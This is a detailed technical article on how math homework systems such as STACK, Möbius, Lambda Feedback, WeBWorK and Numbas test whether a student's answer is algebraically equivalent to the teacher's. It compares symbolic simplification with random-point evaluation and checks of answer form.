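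Keeping only the numerators can lead to the opposite error. AlgEquiv accepts 1/x + 1/y = 2 for y = x/(2x−1), because the numerators differ only in sign once both equations are put over a common denominator. The point (0, 0) satisfies the second equation, but the first is undefined there. Most teachers would accept the answer anyway, but a question about which points lie on the curve would need another check.

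Question authors can't correct the ratio test by telling Maxima that a variable is positive. STACK's documentation gives the example of a = cx³/x and ax = cx³. The second equation has the extra solution x = 0, so the ratio contains an x and the test returns false. Declaring that x > 0 rules out the extra solution, but the ratio still contains an x. The declaration would only matter if AlgEquiv solved the equations and discarded roots that weren't positive.

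STACK has a separate test, SysEquiv, for systems of polynomial equations in several variables. It uses Gröbner bases to decide whether two lists of polynomials generate the same set of further polynomials (their "ideal"). SysEquiv doesn't check whether the student has solved anything, so a student can pass by copying out the original equations. It also counts an extra variable as a difference. If the teacher's equations are 90 = vt and 90 = (v+5)(t−1/4), a student who introduces d = 90 and writes d in place of 90 fails, unless the question's author first uses a STACK function to substitute the value of d.

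### Recorded results on hard cases

The table sorts some of STACK's recorded results for AlgEquiv. A "defensible refusal" means the two answers differ for some values of the variables, or are different numbers. A "silent change of domain" means AlgEquiv accepts an answer that is defined for different inputs than the teacher's.

| Student's answer | Teacher's answer | Accepted? | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|
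| ∛(√108+10) − ∛(√108−10) | 2 | no | false negative |
| log\|x²−9\| | log\|x−3\| + log\|x+3\| | no | false negative |
| 452 | 4.52×10² | no | false negative |
| arctan(1/2) | π/2 − arctan 2 | no | false negative |
| \|x\| < 2 | −2 < x and x < 2 | no | false negative |
| (a^b)^c | a^(bc) | only if a > 0 is declared | defensible refusal |
| x | √(x²) | no | defensible refusal |
| √((x−3)(x−5)) | √(x−3)·√(x−5) | no | defensible refusal |
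| 0.33 | 1/3 | no | defensible refusal |
| x − 1 | (x²−1)/(x+1) | yes | silent change of domain |
| log(a²b) | 2·log a + log b | yes | silent change of domain |

Some of these results may differ in the newest versions of STACK. Its current documentation still describes the cube roots and 452 as failures, but STACK's *Development History* records a major rewrite of the Maxima code in April 2026 and support for newer versions of Maxima in June 2026. Either change could affect what the simplifier can do.

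**False negatives.** The expression ∛(√108 + 10) − ∛(√108 − 10), from Girolamo Cardano's sixteenth-century algebra book *Ars Magna*, equals 2. Since √108 = 6√3, (√3 + 1)³ expands to √108 + 10 and (√3 − 1)³ to √108 − 10, so the cube roots are √3 + 1 and √3 − 1, which differ by 2. Maxima doesn't recognize these cubes, although it does handle some nested roots. For instance, AlgEquiv accepts √(11 + 6√2) for 3 + √2.

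Many of the other failures that STACK lists are equally obscure, such as an identity with thirtieth roots and a formula for cos(2π/17). But a first-year student could easily write arctan(1/2) where the teacher has π/2 − arctan 2, and a school student could write |x| < 2. AlgEquiv accepts x² < 4 for the same interval, so the absolute value seems to cause the failure.

Absolute values also cause the failure with logarithms. The two expressions are equal wherever they are defined, because |x²−9| = |x−3|·|x+3| and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. STACK's test suite nevertheless records the rejection as the expected result. The same list marks the rejection of |x²−4| for |x−2|·|x+2| as a failure, though both cases depend on the same fact about absolute values. The developers may have recorded what the software did in the first case and what it ought to do in the second.

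At least one entry has the opposite fault. The list records a failure because AlgEquiv rejects the student's answer a(1+√2) = b when the expected answer is a = b(√2−1)/3. However, (1+√2)(√2−1) = 1, so the student's equation gives a = b(√2−1), without the 3. AlgEquiv is right to reject the answer, and the test case is wrong. Anyone who uses such a list to judge an answer test has to check the mathematics of each entry as well as the recorded mark.

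AlgEquiv doesn't accept 4.52×10² as equal to 452 because Maxima stores decimals in binary, where 4.52 has no exact representation. STACK's *Numerical rounding* explains that 4.52×10² comes out slightly below 452, so the difference isn't exactly zero and the test returns false. Rounding errors can also arise within a calculation. Maxima displays 1 − (0.29 + 0.18 + 0.35) as 0.18, but STACK's developers report that subtracting 0.18 leaves about 5.55×10⁻¹⁷. Question authors can't easily predict which decimals will cause trouble, since AlgEquiv accepts 0.5 for 1/2 and 0.051 for 51/1000. STACK's developers advise using a numerical test for any answer with decimals, or calculating with fractions and converting to a decimal only at the end.

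STACK's developers chose many of these cases because they are difficult, so the list doesn't show how often AlgEquiv rejects students' correct answers in practice. Bradford and colleagues wrote in 2010 that STACK, Maple T.A. and WeBWorK all seemed to test mathematical correctness well within their scope. That is plausible for most courses, but an author whose questions involve absolute values or inverse trigonometric functions should test AlgEquiv on several correct forms of the answer before using it.

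Some of AlgEquiv's refusals are defensible. Many students learn (a^b)^c = a^(bc) as a law of indices, but it can fail when a is negative. If a = −1, b = 2 and c = 1/2, the left side is √1 = 1 and the right side is (−1)¹ = −1. AlgEquiv therefore rejects the two expressions as equivalent unless the question's author declares that a > 0. It also rejects x as equivalent to √(x²) but accepts |x|, because √(x²) is −x when x is negative.

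The two square roots in the table also differ. At x = 0, the student's answer is √15, while the teacher's is √(−3)·√(−5), which equals −√15 in the complex numbers and is undefined in the real numbers.

Whether such a refusal is fair to the student depends on the question. If a textbook says that all letters stand for positive numbers, a student who writes (a^b)^c for a^(bc) is right, and AlgEquiv gives a false negative. The question's author has to give the software the same assumption, which is easy to forget because human readers supply it without noticing.

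Simplifying an expression can silently change its domain. The expression (x²−1)/(x+1) is undefined at x = −1, but Maxima cancels the common factor and returns x − 1, which has the value −2 there. The two expressions count as algebraically equivalent because they agree wherever both are defined. Teachers want this for most questions, and it also avoids the false negative that Wild described for (x²−1)/(x−1) and x + 1.

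The logarithms in the last row differ for every negative a. If a = −3 and b = 1, then log(a²b) is log 9, but 2·log a is undefined for real numbers. AlgEquiv accepts this pair but rejects log|x²−9| for log|x−3| + log|x+3|, even though their domains are identical. The result evidently depends on Maxima's rules for logarithms and absolute values, and has little to do with how closely the two functions agree.

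Ignoring the domain causes a false positive only if the question is about the domain. Suppose a question asks for a function that equals x − 1 everywhere except at x = −1, where it must be undefined. The answer x − 1 is wrong because it is defined at x = −1, but it passes AlgEquiv. STACK's natural_domain function works out where an expression is defined, so a question author could try comparing the domains separately. The author would have to make sure that Maxima doesn't cancel the common factor first.

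### Comparisons that the question's author writes

In Möbius, formerly Maple T.A., a question author can either leave the comparison to the system or write it in Maple. The University of Waterloo's *How To* guide for Möbius explains both options for questions on indefinite integrals. With the "Mathematical Formula" type, the author stores an answer and tells students which letter to use for the constant of integration. This is quick to set up, but it doesn't allow part marks and displays the correct answer as a line of typed code. With a Maple-graded question, the author writes a short program that returns the mark.

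The guide's program starts with the same idea as AlgEquiv. It calculates

simplify(simplify($RESPONSE) − simplify($Ans))

where $RESPONSE is the student's answer and $Ans is the stored answer without a constant. It then gives a mark according to the result:

- If the difference is one of eight accepted names for a constant, such as C, c, K or k, the student gets full marks.
- If the difference is 0, the student has left out the constant and gets 0.8.
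- If the difference is anything else, the student gets 0.

This works when the student's answer differs from the stored one only by the constant, but correct antiderivatives can differ in other ways. Suppose the question asks for the integral of 2·sin x·cos x and the author stores sin²x. A student who types −cos²x + C is right, because −cos²x and sin²x differ by 1. But the program subtracts the stored answer and gets C − 1, which isn't on the list, so the student gets 0. A student who types the incomplete answer sin²x, without the constant, gets 0.8.

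A student who uses a letter that isn't on the list, such as A, also gets 0. A correct answer that Maple fails to simplify gets 0 too, because the last branch doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from an undecided one. An author could reduce this risk by writing a numerical check to run before the last branch.

The comparison also has to receive the right data. According to a comment in the guide's code, its author began passing the stored answer through a separate call to Maple in July 2021, because the simpler method didn't work for complicated answers. According to another comment, names such as C1 need quotation marks or Möbius won't use them properly. Such mistakes can affect every student who attempts the question.

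Like AlgEquiv, this comparison ignores the form of the answer. Möbius authors can also check the form in the same program, and this freedom is the main advantage of Maple grading. The disadvantage, which Sangwin also described in AiM, is that each author has to write and debug the code.

### A checker built on SymPy

Lambda Feedback, an online platform for exercises with automatic feedback, uses SymPy, a computer algebra system written in Python. By default, its checker tests whether the response and the stored answer are symbolically equal, according to the platform's documentation, *CompareExpressions*. Exercise authors can replace this test with a list of mathematical statements, all of which must be true for the response to pass. The documentation warns that this option is still under development, rarely gives suitable feedback and can be hard to debug.

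The checker has limited support for equations, which it compares up to a multiple, as STACK does. If the stored answer is x² − 5y² − 7 = 0, it accepts 2x² = 10y² + 14. (The formula in the documentation divides the two sides of the student's equation, where it presumably should subtract them.)

Lambda Feedback and STACK differ in how much they assume about variables. Lambda Feedback's documentation points out that √a/√b and √(a/b) aren't equal in general. With a = 1 and b = −1, for example, the first is −i and the second is i. The documentation advises question authors to declare a and b positive if an answer contains fractional powers. Maxima, the computer algebra system STACK uses, makes a similar simplification without any declaration. In STACK's test results, AlgEquiv accepts 2π√(m/k) for 2π/√(k/m), two ways to write the period of a mass on a spring.

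Maxima's behaviour is more convenient for physics and engineering, where masses and spring constants are positive and a question author could easily forget to declare them so. SymPy's more conservative behaviour is safer for complex numbers, where the sign of a root may be what the question is testing. The same correct answer could therefore get a different mark if an author moves the question from one system to the other, even though both are meant to test whether two expressions are equal.

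## Testing equivalence by evaluating at random points

WeBWorK and Numbas use the method in Wild's early examples. They check whether the student's answer and the teacher's answer have the same values at randomly chosen inputs, without simplifying either one. This is called random-point evaluation, and the inputs are called test points. Suppose the teacher's answer is x² + 2x + 1 and the software picks x = 1.5. The teacher's answer and (x+1)² both equal 6.25 at that point, but x² + 2x + 2 equals 7.25, so it can't be equivalent to the teacher's answer.

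In principle, n + 1 points are enough to test whether two polynomials of degree n or less are equal, because the difference between two different ones has at most n roots. For example, two quadratics that agree exactly at three points are the same quadratic. In practice, computers store most values only approximately, so the software has to allow a tolerance, and a wrong answer may fall within it. Many functions are also undefined for some inputs, and two correct answers may be undefined at different inputs.

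### How WeBWorK compares two formulas

WeBWorK's *Formula (MathObject Class)* documents the settings that control the comparison. With the default settings it works as follows:

1. WeBWorK draws five test points at random, with each variable between −2 and 2.
2. It evaluates the teacher's answer at each point. If the teacher's answer is undefined there, WeBWorK discards the point and draws another. If it can't find enough usable points, it stops with an error message.
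3. It evaluates the student's answer at the same points. If the student's answer is undefined at any of them, WeBWorK rejects it and tells the student that the domains differ.
4. It compares the two values at each point. They agree if they differ by no more than a fixed percentage of the teacher's value, which is the relative tolerance.
5. It accepts the student's answer only if the values agree at every point.

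Step 4 needs an exception near zero. If the teacher's value is exactly 0, any percentage of it is also 0, so any rounding error would make a correct answer fail. WeBWorK therefore ignores the percentage when either value is below 10⁻¹⁴ in absolute value, and accepts any difference smaller than 10⁻¹².

Sources give conflicting figures for WeBWorK's relative tolerance. Paul Pearson, who answers many questions on WeBWorK's forum, says the default is 0.1% and can be changed in a course's configuration. But the sample settings in WeBWorK's documentation use 0.0001, or 0.01%. The calculations below use Pearson's figure.

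WeBWorK treats undefined values differently depending on whose answer they come from. Suppose the teacher's answer is ln x and a student types ln|x|. The teacher's answer is undefined for negative x, so WeBWorK discards every negative point. The two functions agree at all the others, so the student passes. If the teacher's answer is ln|x| and the student types ln x, WeBWorK keeps the negative points, and the student's answer fails at the first one. It passes only if all five points are positive, which has a probability of 1 in 32.

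Question authors can change this by turning on checkUndefinedPoints. WeBWorK then keeps the points where the teacher's answer is undefined and requires the student's answer to be undefined there too. With the setting on, an author can make WeBWorK reject x − 1, which AlgEquiv accepts, by storing (x²−1)/(x+1) as the teacher's answer and adding −1 to the test points.

WeBWorK's older checkers drew points from a narrower interval, which Arnold Pizer gives as essentially 0 to 1 in the thread that Sanchis started. Davide Cervone adds that the newer checkers can use a wider interval partly because they discard points outside the domain. The wider interval is an improvement because a checker that compares answers only at points between 0 and 1 cannot distinguish x from |x|.

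### Numbas and other systems

Numbas follows the same general procedure but leaves more choices to the question author. According to Numbas' *Mathematical expression*, the author sets the range the points are drawn from, the number of points and the accuracy, and picks one of four ways to compare the values. One limits the absolute difference and another limits the relative difference. The other two round both values, either to a number of decimal places or to a number of significant figures, and require the results to be equal.

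Rounding is the riskiest of the four. Suppose an author compares values to two decimal places. At one of the test points, the teacher's answer might evaluate to 0.12500000 and an equivalent answer to 0.12499999, because of a rounding error in the calculation. The first rounds to 0.13 and the second to 0.12, so the comparison fails. They would have passed if the test had instead allowed a small difference between the unrounded values.

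Numbas authors can also choose how many points have to fail before Numbas marks an answer wrong. A higher number protects students from an occasional bad point but lets more wrong answers through. If a wrong answer has an even chance of agreeing with the correct one at each of five points, it passes all five 1 time in 32. If the author tolerates one failure, it passes 6 times in 32.

Unlike WeBWorK, Numbas relies on the author to avoid undefined values. The author either sets a range on which the correct answer is always defined or writes a "variable value generator", a short expression that produces suitable values.

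Generators are also necessary for equations. Numbas treats two equations as equivalent if they are true at the same points, but random points almost never satisfy an equation such as x² + y² = 1. If all the test points are off the circle, the equation is false at every one of them. The equation x² + y² = −1 has no real solutions, so it is false at those points too, and Numbas would accept it as equivalent.

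Numbas's documentation suggests testing ten points, giving y the value √(1−x²) about half the time and a random value otherwise. The chance that none of the ten is on the circle is 1 in 1,024. However, √(1−x²) is never negative, so every test point generated this way is on the upper half of the circle. A student who answers y = √(1−x²) omits the lower half, but that equation is true at exactly the same test points as the correct one, so Numbas will presumably accept it. A question author can prevent this by also choosing the sign of y at random.

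Comparing solutions avoids two of the false negatives that AlgEquiv's ratio test produces. The equations (x−2)² = 0 and x = 2 have the same solutions, and so do s²·e^(st) = 0 and s² = 0. Numbas should accept both pairs as equivalent if the generator sometimes produces a solution.

*FormulaGrader*, part of the mitxgrader grading library for MIT's online courses, also assigns random values to the variables, and it accepts an answer if it agrees with the author's answer often enough. WebAssign, a commercial homework system, by default uses three fixed values of x, about 0.12, 0.35 and 0.89, with a tolerance of 0.001. Fixed values guarantee that two students who type the same answer get the same mark. But WebAssign's default values are all positive, so a student who types |x| instead of x would always pass.

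### Wrong answers within the tolerance

Pearson explains how a wrong answer can pass every time. The teacher's answer is 0.1(10000 + x), which equals 1000 + 0.1x, and the student types 1000. Between −2 and 2, the teacher's answer ranges from 999.8 to 1000.2. A tolerance of 0.1% allows a difference of about 1, and 1000 is never off by more than 0.2, so the student gets full marks whatever points WeBWorK draws, even though the answer doesn't contain x.

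If the teacher's answer is 1000 + x, the result depends on which points are chosen. The student's answer of 1000 is off by |x|, so it passes at a point if |x| is less than about 1, which covers half of the interval from −2 to 2. The chance of passing at all five points is (1/2)⁵, or about 1 in 32. If 200 students made this mistake, about six would get full marks.

If WeBWorK drew new points for each submission, a student could also pass by submitting the same wrong answer repeatedly. The chance of failing n times in a row is (31/32)ⁿ, which falls to about one half at n = 22. Few students would submit the same answer 22 times, but a program easily could.

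Pearson recommends a wider interval or an absolute tolerance for such questions. With an absolute tolerance of 0.01, the answer 1000 would pass against 1000 + 0.1x only where |x| is less than 0.1. That range is one twentieth of the interval, so the chance of passing at all five points is 1 in 3.2 million. But a suitable absolute tolerance depends on the size of the answer. A limit of 0.01 is strict for values near 1000 but useless near 0.001.

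### Do the points change between submissions?

WeBWorK's current code appears to use the same points each time a student submits an answer to a problem. Each student's copy of the problem has a stored number, called a seed, which determines all of its random choices, and the checker uses this seed when it compares formulas.

Reports on the forum support this. In *Error*, Spencer asked about a problem that failed only for some seeds. Alex Jordan, who has written many WeBWorK problems, replied that the seed controls which test points the comparison uses. In *One random seed can't generate enough comparison points*, Shulman found that a library question failed every time with seed 1157, though its formula is defined for all positive x.

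However, WeBWorK's *Setting the Domain for Answer Checking*, a sample problem, advises authors to reload the page several times after submitting an answer, because reloading changes the test points. At least one user has also seen the same answer get different results on different submissions. The behaviour may have changed between versions, or these users may have been working somewhere that assigned a new seed each time.

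Fixed points make questions easier to repair, since a teacher who knows the seed can reproduce the error. When zullil (2012), in *Bug 2468*, reported that WeBWorK couldn't find enough test points, a developer couldn't reproduce the fault and asked for the seed. But if WeBWorK wrongly rejects a student's correct answer, with fixed points it will reject that answer every time, whereas if the points changed, the student could try again and might pass.

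### Roots of negative numbers

The user who saw different results was Bentley Garrett, whose question had the correct answer

1/(cos x·(1 − 3 tan x)^(1/3)).

Garrett typed an equivalent answer,

1/(cos³x − 3 sin x·cos²x)^(1/3),

and submitted it over and over. Sometimes WeBWorK accepted it and sometimes it didn't. The two are equivalent because cos³x·(1 − 3 tan x) = cos³x − 3 sin x·cos²x, so the student's version just moves cos x inside the cube root.

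The likely cause is how the computer calculates cube roots. In a thread about a different function, Garrett, signing as Bentley, mentions an earlier error message for (1 − 3 tan x)^(1/3) and attributes it to the software calculating a^(1/3) as e^((1/3)·ln a). This only works if a is positive, because the logarithm of a negative number isn't real, so the software can't calculate that the cube root of −8 is −2.

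It is possible to reconstruct how often the equivalent answer would pass. The calculation assumes that no negative number has a computed cube root and that WeBWorK draws its points evenly from −2 to 2:

- From −π/2 to about 0.32, both cube roots have a positive number inside, so the answers agree. This stretch is about 1.89 long.
- From π/2 to 2, 1 − 3 tan x is positive but cos x is negative. The teacher's answer is defined, but the student's has a negative number inside the cube root. This stretch is about 0.43 long.
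- Everywhere else, the teacher's answer is undefined and WeBWorK discards the point.

The student's answer is therefore undefined at 0.43/(1.89 + 0.43), or about 18%, of the points that WeBWorK keeps. The chance that it is defined at all five points is 0.815⁵, or about 36%. This fits Garrett's mixed results, but Garrett didn't report the test points or count the rejections.

If WeBWorK drew new points each time, a student with this answer would have about a 74% chance of passing within three attempts. With fixed points, about 64% of the students who typed it would never pass.

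An author needs an interval on which every correct version of the answer is defined, such as −1.5 to 0.3. Garrett concluded from the replies that an interval inside the function's domain would be safe, but the equivalent answer fails between π/2 and 2, which is inside the domain of the teacher's answer as the software computes it. One reply used the interval from 2 to 5 to show how to write the setting. If Garrett had copied that interval, the equivalent answer would have passed only about once in 8,000 times.

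WeBWorK's *Formula Test Points for Evaluation* gives a simpler rule of using only positive numbers for any variable raised to a non-integer power, including a cube root. This works when only the variable is under the root. For a root of a longer expression, such as 1 − 3 tan x, the question's author has to work out where the expression is positive.

The same problem can occur with two variables. Bruce stored an answer of the form (x^a·y^b)^(1/c), and WeBWorK rejected a student's answer of x^(a/c)·y^(b/c). In the simplest case, the stored answer is √(xy) and the student's is √x·√y. The first is defined when x and y have the same sign, but the second only when both are positive. The student's answer is therefore undefined at half of the usable points, and it passes only 1 time in 32.

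Bruce then stored the second form instead. WeBWorK now seemed to accept both versions, because it discarded points where either variable was negative. But in the simplest case only a quarter of random points have two positive coordinates, and one student got a message that WeBWorK couldn't find enough valid points. Cervone solved this by drawing both variables from 0.1 to 1. This range also fits the question better, because the question involved log x and log y, which are only defined for positive x and y.

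### "Can't generate enough valid points"

WeBWorK shows this message when it stops the comparison after discarding too many points. This is better than a silent false negative, because the student can see that something went wrong. But the student still doesn't get the mark, and the message gives no guidance on what to do.

Simple questions can produce this error. In *comparing MathObjects Formulas (problem generating test points)*, Boshuck describes a question that asks for the derivative of √(6x). With seed 1728, WeBWorK showed the message and marked the correct answer, 6/(2√(6x)), as incorrect. The derivative is defined for every positive x, which is half of the default interval, so most students would probably never see the problem. Pearson's fix was to draw x from 1 to 5.

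Garrett's second question was more likely to fail. Its answer, 2/(t²√(8eᵗ − 8e + 1)), is defined only when t is greater than about 0.95, a range that covers about a quarter of the default interval.

The message can still appear when an author has set an interval. In Spencer's problem, students had to simplify a root and type the numerator and denominator in separate boxes. He set limits of 100 to 101 on each of the two stored formulas, but the problem still failed for some seeds. His checking code multiplied the students' answers by the stored ones, and the resulting formulas probably didn't inherit the limits. Pearson advised him to set the limits on the variables instead, so that they would apply to every formula in the problem, and this worked.

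In *Can't generate enough valid points for comparison*, Shillito set the interval from a + 1 to a + 10, where a was a random whole number. The function was defined throughout the interval, but the question worked when a was between 2 and 7 and failed when it was 8 or more. A question author who tested only a few versions could easily have missed the failure.

The fault can also be in WeBWorK. In *test_points vs. limits in Formula objects*, Boshuck had chosen the test points by hand, but a student who typed two expressions instead of one still triggered the message. Cervone found that WeBWorK first evaluated the formulas to determine what type of answer they produced. This step ignored Boshuck's points, so Cervone corrected the code.

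Authors share problems through a library, so one missing interval can affect many courses. More than five years after zullil's report, Jennings (2018) closed *Bug 2986*, which reported the same message in a library problem on derivatives.

### Rounding errors near a zero

Cervone's advice in Sanchis's thread is to avoid points near the zeros of the function, where correct answers can fail because of rounding errors. Suppose the teacher's answer is (x−1)⁷ and a student correctly types the expansion,

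x⁷ − 7x⁶ + 21x⁵ − 35x⁴ + 35x³ − 21x² + 7x − 1.

At x = 1.02, the value is 0.02⁷, or about 1.3 × 10⁻¹². The computer evaluates the expansion by adding and subtracting terms as large as 38, each stored to about 16 significant digits, so the total has a rounding error of roughly 10⁻¹⁴. That is nearly 1% of the value, and the tolerance is 0.1%, so WeBWorK would probably reject the expansion.

The special rule for values near zero doesn't help, because it only applies below 10⁻¹⁴. In this example, the teacher's value is that small only when x is within 0.01 of 1. The expansion passes there, but it is likely to fail when x is between 0.01 and 0.02 away from 1 on either side. Those two bands make up about 0.5% of the default interval, so roughly one student in 40 would have at least one test point in them.

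Cervone said the thresholds are so tight that the rule usually takes effect too late. Pizer agreed that they were very tight and said he and Michael Gage had probably set them when they wrote the comparison in about 1996. He called the values an educated guess, "but not a very educated" one, and asked Cervone to suggest better ones. But the documentation of the newer checkers lists the same two values.

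Higher thresholds would have a drawback too. If WeBWorK accepted any difference below 10⁻⁶ whenever a value was below 10⁻⁶, it would accept 2 × 10⁻⁷ for 10⁻⁷, which could be a serious error in a physics question. Cervone suggested instead discarding the points that give the largest and smallest values. This would avoid many of the points near a zero without changing the tolerance, although discarding a single point wouldn't be enough if two were close to zeros.

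Meanwhile, question authors have to choose test points away from the function's zeros. Pearson usually chooses an interval on which the function's absolute value stays between 10⁻⁴ and 1,000. A test point exactly at a zero is often harmless, though, because both values are then 0 or close enough for the special rule to apply. WeBWorK's *Formula Test Points*, another sample problem, tests √(x²−4) at −3, −2, 2, 3 and 4, and the function is zero at −2 and 2.

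### Choosing the points by hand

A single interval isn't suitable when the domain has several parts. The function √(x²−4) is defined for x ≤ −2 and x ≥ 2, so any interval on which it is defined leaves out one side. Testing only from 2 to 5 would accept x·√(1 − 4/x²), which has the wrong sign when x is negative. WeBWorK's sample problem includes test points on both sides, which would reveal the error.

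An author can replace the random points with chosen ones or add a few chosen points to them. Adding points is usually safer, because an author who relies only on chosen points may pick ones where a common mistake gives the right value. For instance, x² and 2x are equal at 0 and 2. Chosen points are also the same for every student unless the author includes a random element.

Even well-chosen points can fail if they are entered in the wrong format. Garrett wanted to test x√(1+24x) at x = 2, 3, 4 and 5, but WeBWorK could not evaluate it at any of them. The problem also declared a variable y, which this answer didn't use, and each point must include a value for every declared variable, in alphabetical order. Pearson solved this by writing pairs such as (2, 1), where the 1 is an arbitrary value for y.

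WeBWorK has a diagnostic mode to help authors with this work, which graphs the two answers together and lists the test points with the difference at each one. But it only works once WeBWorK has found enough points, so it couldn't help Shulman find out what was wrong with seed 1157.

### Answers that agree only on a curve

In some questions the variables are not independent. A standard calculus exercise asks for dy/dx on the circle x² + y² = 1. Most students get −x/y, but a student who uses another method might get xy/(x²−1). On the circle, x² − 1 equals −y², so the second answer reduces to the first. Away from the circle the two answers differ. At x = 0.5 and y = 1, for example, −x/y is −0.5 and xy/(x²−1) is about −0.67.

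WeBWorK normally chooses x and y separately, so its points are almost never on the circle and it rejects the second answer. In a thread started by Fitzpatrick (2025) in *WeBWorK debugging*, Jordan says that students lost marks for good answers this way when he first wrote such problems. The second derivative is likely to cause more trouble, because many students leave it as −(x²+y²)/y³, while others notice that x² + y² is 1 and write −1/y³.

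Jordan solves this by testing only at points on the curve. For the circle, the author can pick a random t and use the point (cos t, sin t). For most other curves, the author has to pick x at random and solve for y, or the other way round.

The problem that Fitzpatrick was trying to repair tested answers at random points on the curve (3x² + 2y³)⁴ = 2, where dy/dx is −x/y². Some students got a division-by-zero error. One reported the test point (−0.6296…, 0), which is at the left end of the range for x. The teacher's own answer is undefined there because y is 0. The code picked x five times from a list of about 126 values that included this endpoint, so about 4% of students, or around eight in a course of 200, would be expected to get it at least once.

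Jordan suggested repeating the random choice until none of the y values was zero. When Fitzpatrick turned on the code that varied the numbers in the question, a second error appeared. For even powers of y, the code put a plus-or-minus sign inside a root instead of in front of it, so it sometimes tried to take an even root of a negative number.

Another participant, Geoffrey Cox, proposed deleting the special points and letting WeBWorK choose its own. Fitzpatrick found that this worked and thought the points didn't need to be on the curve. Cox's change gets rid of the errors, but it brings back the false negative that Jordan wrote the code to prevent. Whether the special points are worth keeping depends on how often students give an answer that is equivalent only on the curve. Such answers may be rare for a first derivative like −x/y², and Jordan himself wasn't worried about xy/(x²−1). For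 second derivatives, the extra code is probably worth the trouble.

### Comparison with symbolic simplification

The table compares AlgEquiv with WeBWorK's default settings on some of the pairs discussed above. The AlgEquiv results come from STACK's recorded tests, except those in the third and last rows, which follow from AlgEquiv's method. The WeBWorK results are calculated using the procedure above.

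| Student's answer | Teacher's answer | AlgEquiv | WeBWorK |
|---|---|---|---|
| arctan(1/2) | π/2 − arctan 2 | rejects | accepts |
| log\|x²−9\| | log\|x−3\| + log\|x+3\| | rejects | accepts |
| 0.3333 | 1/3 | rejects | accepts |
| polynomial of degree 13 with its constant term off by 1 | 512(2x+5)⁷(5x−1)⁵(70x+67) | rejects | accepts about 98% of the time |
| x | √(x²) | rejects | accepts about 1 time in 32 |
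| √((x−3)(x−5)) | √(x−3)·√(x−5) | rejects | can't find valid points |
| x − 1 | (x²−1)/(x+1) | accepts | accepts |
| xy/(x²−1) | −x/y | rejects | rejects |

WeBWorK gets the first two pairs right because its test doesn't rely on identities. An author needs to store only one correct answer, and the test accepts every equivalent one that is defined at the test points. This is a considerable advantage in trigonometry and calculus, where a correct answer can take many forms.

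The polynomial shows the opposite weakness. Its constant term is about −2.7 billion, so an error of 1 usually falls well within the 0.1% tolerance. WeBWorK would detect the error only if a test point fell within about 0.009 of x = 1/5, where the polynomial is close to zero, whereas AlgEquiv always detects it. Few students will type that polynomial, but the same weakness affects any answer with a large term and a small one, such as 1000 + x.

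Neither method can handle the last pair without help from the question's author. AlgEquiv would find that x² + y² − 1 is a factor of the difference between the two answers, but it has no information that this factor is zero in the question. A STACK author would have to substitute the relation before the test, and a WeBWorK author has to choose points on the curve. The choice of points can also express other assumptions. For example, drawing every variable from 1 to 5 has much the same effect as declaring all variables positive in STACK.

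Evaluating at points can also fail when expressions are too large to simplify. WeBWorK doesn't have to expand (x−a)^6000, but if x − a is 2, the value is about 10^1806, which is too large for ordinary computer arithmetic. If x − a is 1/2, the value is so small that the computer stores it as 0. It would also store (x−a)^5999 as 0, so the two would match.

Like AlgEquiv, random-point evaluation ignores the form of the answer, and constants of integration need separate treatment in either system.

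AlgEquiv is more trustworthy when it accepts an answer, while random-point evaluation is more trustworthy when it finds a clear difference at a point where both answers are defined. A system could therefore run both tests, accepting an answer if the difference between the two expressions simplifies to zero and rejecting it if their values differ by much more than any rounding error. It could pass an answer to a teacher if the values agree at every usable point but the difference doesn't simplify to zero, or if there are too few usable points.

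## Checking the form of an answer as well as its value

If a student has to factor x² − 4x + 4, a test of value alone would accept an unchanged copy of the expression, so the software also has to check the form of the answer.

A teacher who asks students to factor x²−4x+4 needs a test of whether the answer is factored at all, rather than whether it matches one particular factored expression. The computer algebra system Maxima factors the polynomial as (x−2)², but STACK's documentation points out that a teacher might also count (x−2)(x−2), (2−x)² and 4(1−x/2)² as factored. If the student's answer is compared with Maxima's result, EqualComAss would reject all three, because none of them is just a reordering of (x−2)². AlgEquiv would accept all three, but it would also accept the original polynomial.

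### Six tests of form in STACK

STACK's *Algebraic Form* defines six tests of this kind. The table shows what each one checks. Its examples come from the *FacForm*, *Expanded*, *SingleFrac*, *LowestTerms*, *PartFrac* and *CompSquare* lists of results, which STACK generates from its test suite.

| Test | Required form | Also checks equivalence? | Accepts | Rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FacForm | a product of factors that don't factor further over the rational numbers | yes | 2x(x−3) | x(2x−6) |
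| Expanded | the same as the output of Maxima's expand command | no | x² − 1 | (x−1)(x+1) |
| SingleFrac | one fraction, with no fractions inside it | yes | 2/n | a + 1/2 |
| LowestTerms | numerical fractions reduced, and no roots or complex numbers in a denominator | no | √3/3 | 2/4 |
| PartFrac | partial fractions | yes | 1/(n+1) − 1/n | 1/(n(n−1)) |
| CompSquare | a completed square, a(…)² + b | yes | (x−1)² + 1 | x² − 2x + 2 |

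Expanded and LowestTerms ignore the teacher's answer, so an author who uses either alone will accept wrong values. For "expand (x+1)²", Expanded on its own gives full marks to x² + 1, which is a common mistake, and to x² + 7. The author has to run AlgEquiv as well.

With both tests, (x+1)² fails and x² + 2x + 1 passes. The uncollected answer x² + x + x + 1 probably passes too. STACK's documentation describes that answer as expanded, and the test for expanded form accepts 3 + √12, which Maxima would rewrite as 3 + 2√3. This suggests the test simplifies the student's answer before comparing it with the expanded version. A teacher who wants like terms collected can use EqualComAss instead.

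The other four tests check the value and the form together but give separate feedback on each. If the teacher's answer is 2x − 2 and a student types 2(x+1), FacForm returns false, and the student learns that their answer is factored but not equivalent to the correct one.

These four tests also save the author some work, because the stored answer doesn't need to have the required form. In a partial fractions question, the author can store the original fraction, (9y−8)/(y−4)². PartFrac will accept 9/(y−4) + 28/(y−4)² and reject the stored fraction itself. STACK also has a function that helps authors explain the missing step by rewriting the numerator 9y − 8 as 28 + 9(y−4). Dividing each part by (y−4)² then gives the two partial fractions.

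The names of the tests can mislead an author. LowestTerms checks the numerical fractions in an answer but doesn't cancel common factors in algebraic ones, so it accepts x²/x and (2x)/(4t). SingleFrac doesn't cancel them either, and accepts (x−1)/(x²−1) when the teacher's answer is 1/(x+1). To require a single fraction in its simplest form, the author has to add a separate STACK function, lowesttermsp.

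Some rejections are surprising. SingleFrac accepts 2/n but rejects 2·(1/n), because the latter is a product that contains a fraction. Expanded rejects x² − (a+b)x + ab but accepts x² − ax − bx + ab. Many teachers would prefer the rejected form as an expansion of (x−a)(x−b), since it shows the coefficient of x.

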